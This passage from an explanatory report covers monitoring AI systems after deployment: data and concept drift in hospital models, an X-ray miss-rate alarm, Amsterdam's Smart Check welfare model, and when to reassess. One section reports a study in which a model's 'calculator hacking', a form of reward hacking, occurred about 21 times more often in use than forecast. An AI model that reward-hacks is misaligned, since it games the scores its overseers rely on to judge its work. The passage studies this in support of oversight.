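Missing inputs can also be a useful warning, and counting empty fields takes almost no effort. In Kopanitsa's study, all four systems did worse than in validation, although nobody had changed the models. In its first six months, the system that predicted which patients would need intensive care still ranked them nearly as well as before (an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.82), but its risk percentages had already become less accurate. Its AUROC later fell to 0.78. The decline was associated much more closely with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics, though these associations come from a single organisation.

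#### When the inputs look the same

Neither input alarms nor disagreement between models can detect concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same input. If new guidelines told radiologists to treat very small collapsed lungs as urgent, only new labels would show that the model was missing more urgent cases.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation related to mental health in which precision, the share of the model's positive results that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 and none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. A monitor that used the correct answers detected the decline soon after it began when those answers were available immediately. When the answers arrived months to years late, as is realistic for mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

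For the fixed scanner, the hospital could set an alarm on the number of misses. It expects about 83 collapsed lungs a month there, of which the model should miss one or two at a miss rate of 2%. If the alarm goes off at five misses in a month, it will give a false alarm about once every three years. If the miss rate triples to 6%, there is a 56% chance of an alarm in the first month and an 81% chance within two. The alarm works only if radiologists find the misses, so it would become less sensitive if their own checking declined.

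### Two forecasts that field data overturned

OpenAI published a forecast of one kind of model misbehavior that was too low by a factor of 21. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. Another model then counted how often the replies broke various rules. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000, but the rate in actual use was 35.2. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its answers.

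When the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, most of the error remained, so the sample of conversations was not the main problem. The remaining error probably came from differences between the test setup and the live service, such as how tools behaved. The researchers calculate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. An assessor who had checked only whether the test requests were representative would have missed the differences in setup.

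The method did much better overall than in this case. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average about as accurate as assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The researchers also changed the method after the release, then finalized their predictions before looking at the field data.

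In the second case, the city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city adjusted the weights in the training data, and in tests the gap nearly disappeared. It then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the results with the city's help, found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number mostly rose, and in November the city shelved the project.

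Nobody could fully explain the reversal. Opacity was not the obvious cause, because Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a type of model chosen because people can follow its predictions, with only 15 inputs. The excess of investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low, since more than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy" but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people.

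### What a change does to old evidence

Field data describe the version of the system that produced them. Lange and colleagues left out data from the chatbot's launch day because its developer revised the instructions afterwards. The developer then kept the model, instructions and documents fixed for the whole study. Few operators keep a system this constant. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it. They can't say why, partly because OpenAI had updated the system's instructions in the meantime.

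If the X-ray developer releases a new version, the hospital shouldn't add the new version's results to those from the 45 old cases. It can keep the images and their labels, though, and run the images through the new version in an afternoon. Suppose the new version finds three of the five collapsed lungs that the old one missed, but misses two that the old one found. The number missed falls from five to four, but the hospital should look closely at the two new misses. It also has to ask the developer whether any of these images were used to train the new version.

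Some changes leave most of the evidence valid. If the hospital opens a children's ward and children rise from 5% to 15% of cases, replacing adults on the fixed scanner, the overall miss rate goes from 6.4% to about 7.3%. The hospital can calculate this without new tests because only the shares of cases have changed, provided the new patients resemble the earlier ones.

Silent updates are harder, because the customer of an online chatbot may not know that anything has changed. The customer can check by keeping a private set of requests and repeating them every week. If an update causes failures on 10% of requests that used to work, 30 saved requests have a 96% chance of including at least one. If it breaks only 1%, the customer would need about 300 for a similar chance. Chatbots vary their answers even without an update, so one new failure doesn't prove that the model has changed, but it is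 a reason to repeat the test. A contract that requires notice of changes is simpler, but the customer can use the saved requests to check whether the supplier is complying.

### When to assess again

Published advice covers many of the triggers for a new assessment. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends setting limits in advance, looking for the cause of a decline before changing the model, and repeating all the pre-release tests afterwards. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds separate limits for issuing a warning and for stopping use, and a plan for returning to the previous version. ISO/IEC recommends feeding reported incidents back into the test scenarios.

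The last two triggers in this table, and the advice on which evidence to keep, follow from the X-ray example.

| Trigger | Evidence to keep | What to measure again | Source of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance passes a limit set in advance | Earlier results, for comparison | The affected stratum, once the cause is known | *PRIME 2.0*; *High Time for Pathology AI* |
| New scanner | Miss rates on other scanners | Miss rate on the new one | *High Time for Pathology AI* |
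| New model version | Labelled images not used in training | Every miss rate | *PRIME 2.0*; *High Time for Pathology AI* |
| Change in workflow, such as fewer night staff | Miss rates, if the images stay the same | How often the review catches a miss | *High Time for Pathology AI* |
| Change in the mix of patients | Miss rates within each stratum | Shares of use | X-ray example |
| Saved requests start to fail | The requests and their correct answers | Every failure rate | X-ray example, extended to chatbots |

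These triggers work only if someone monitors the model after release. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift.
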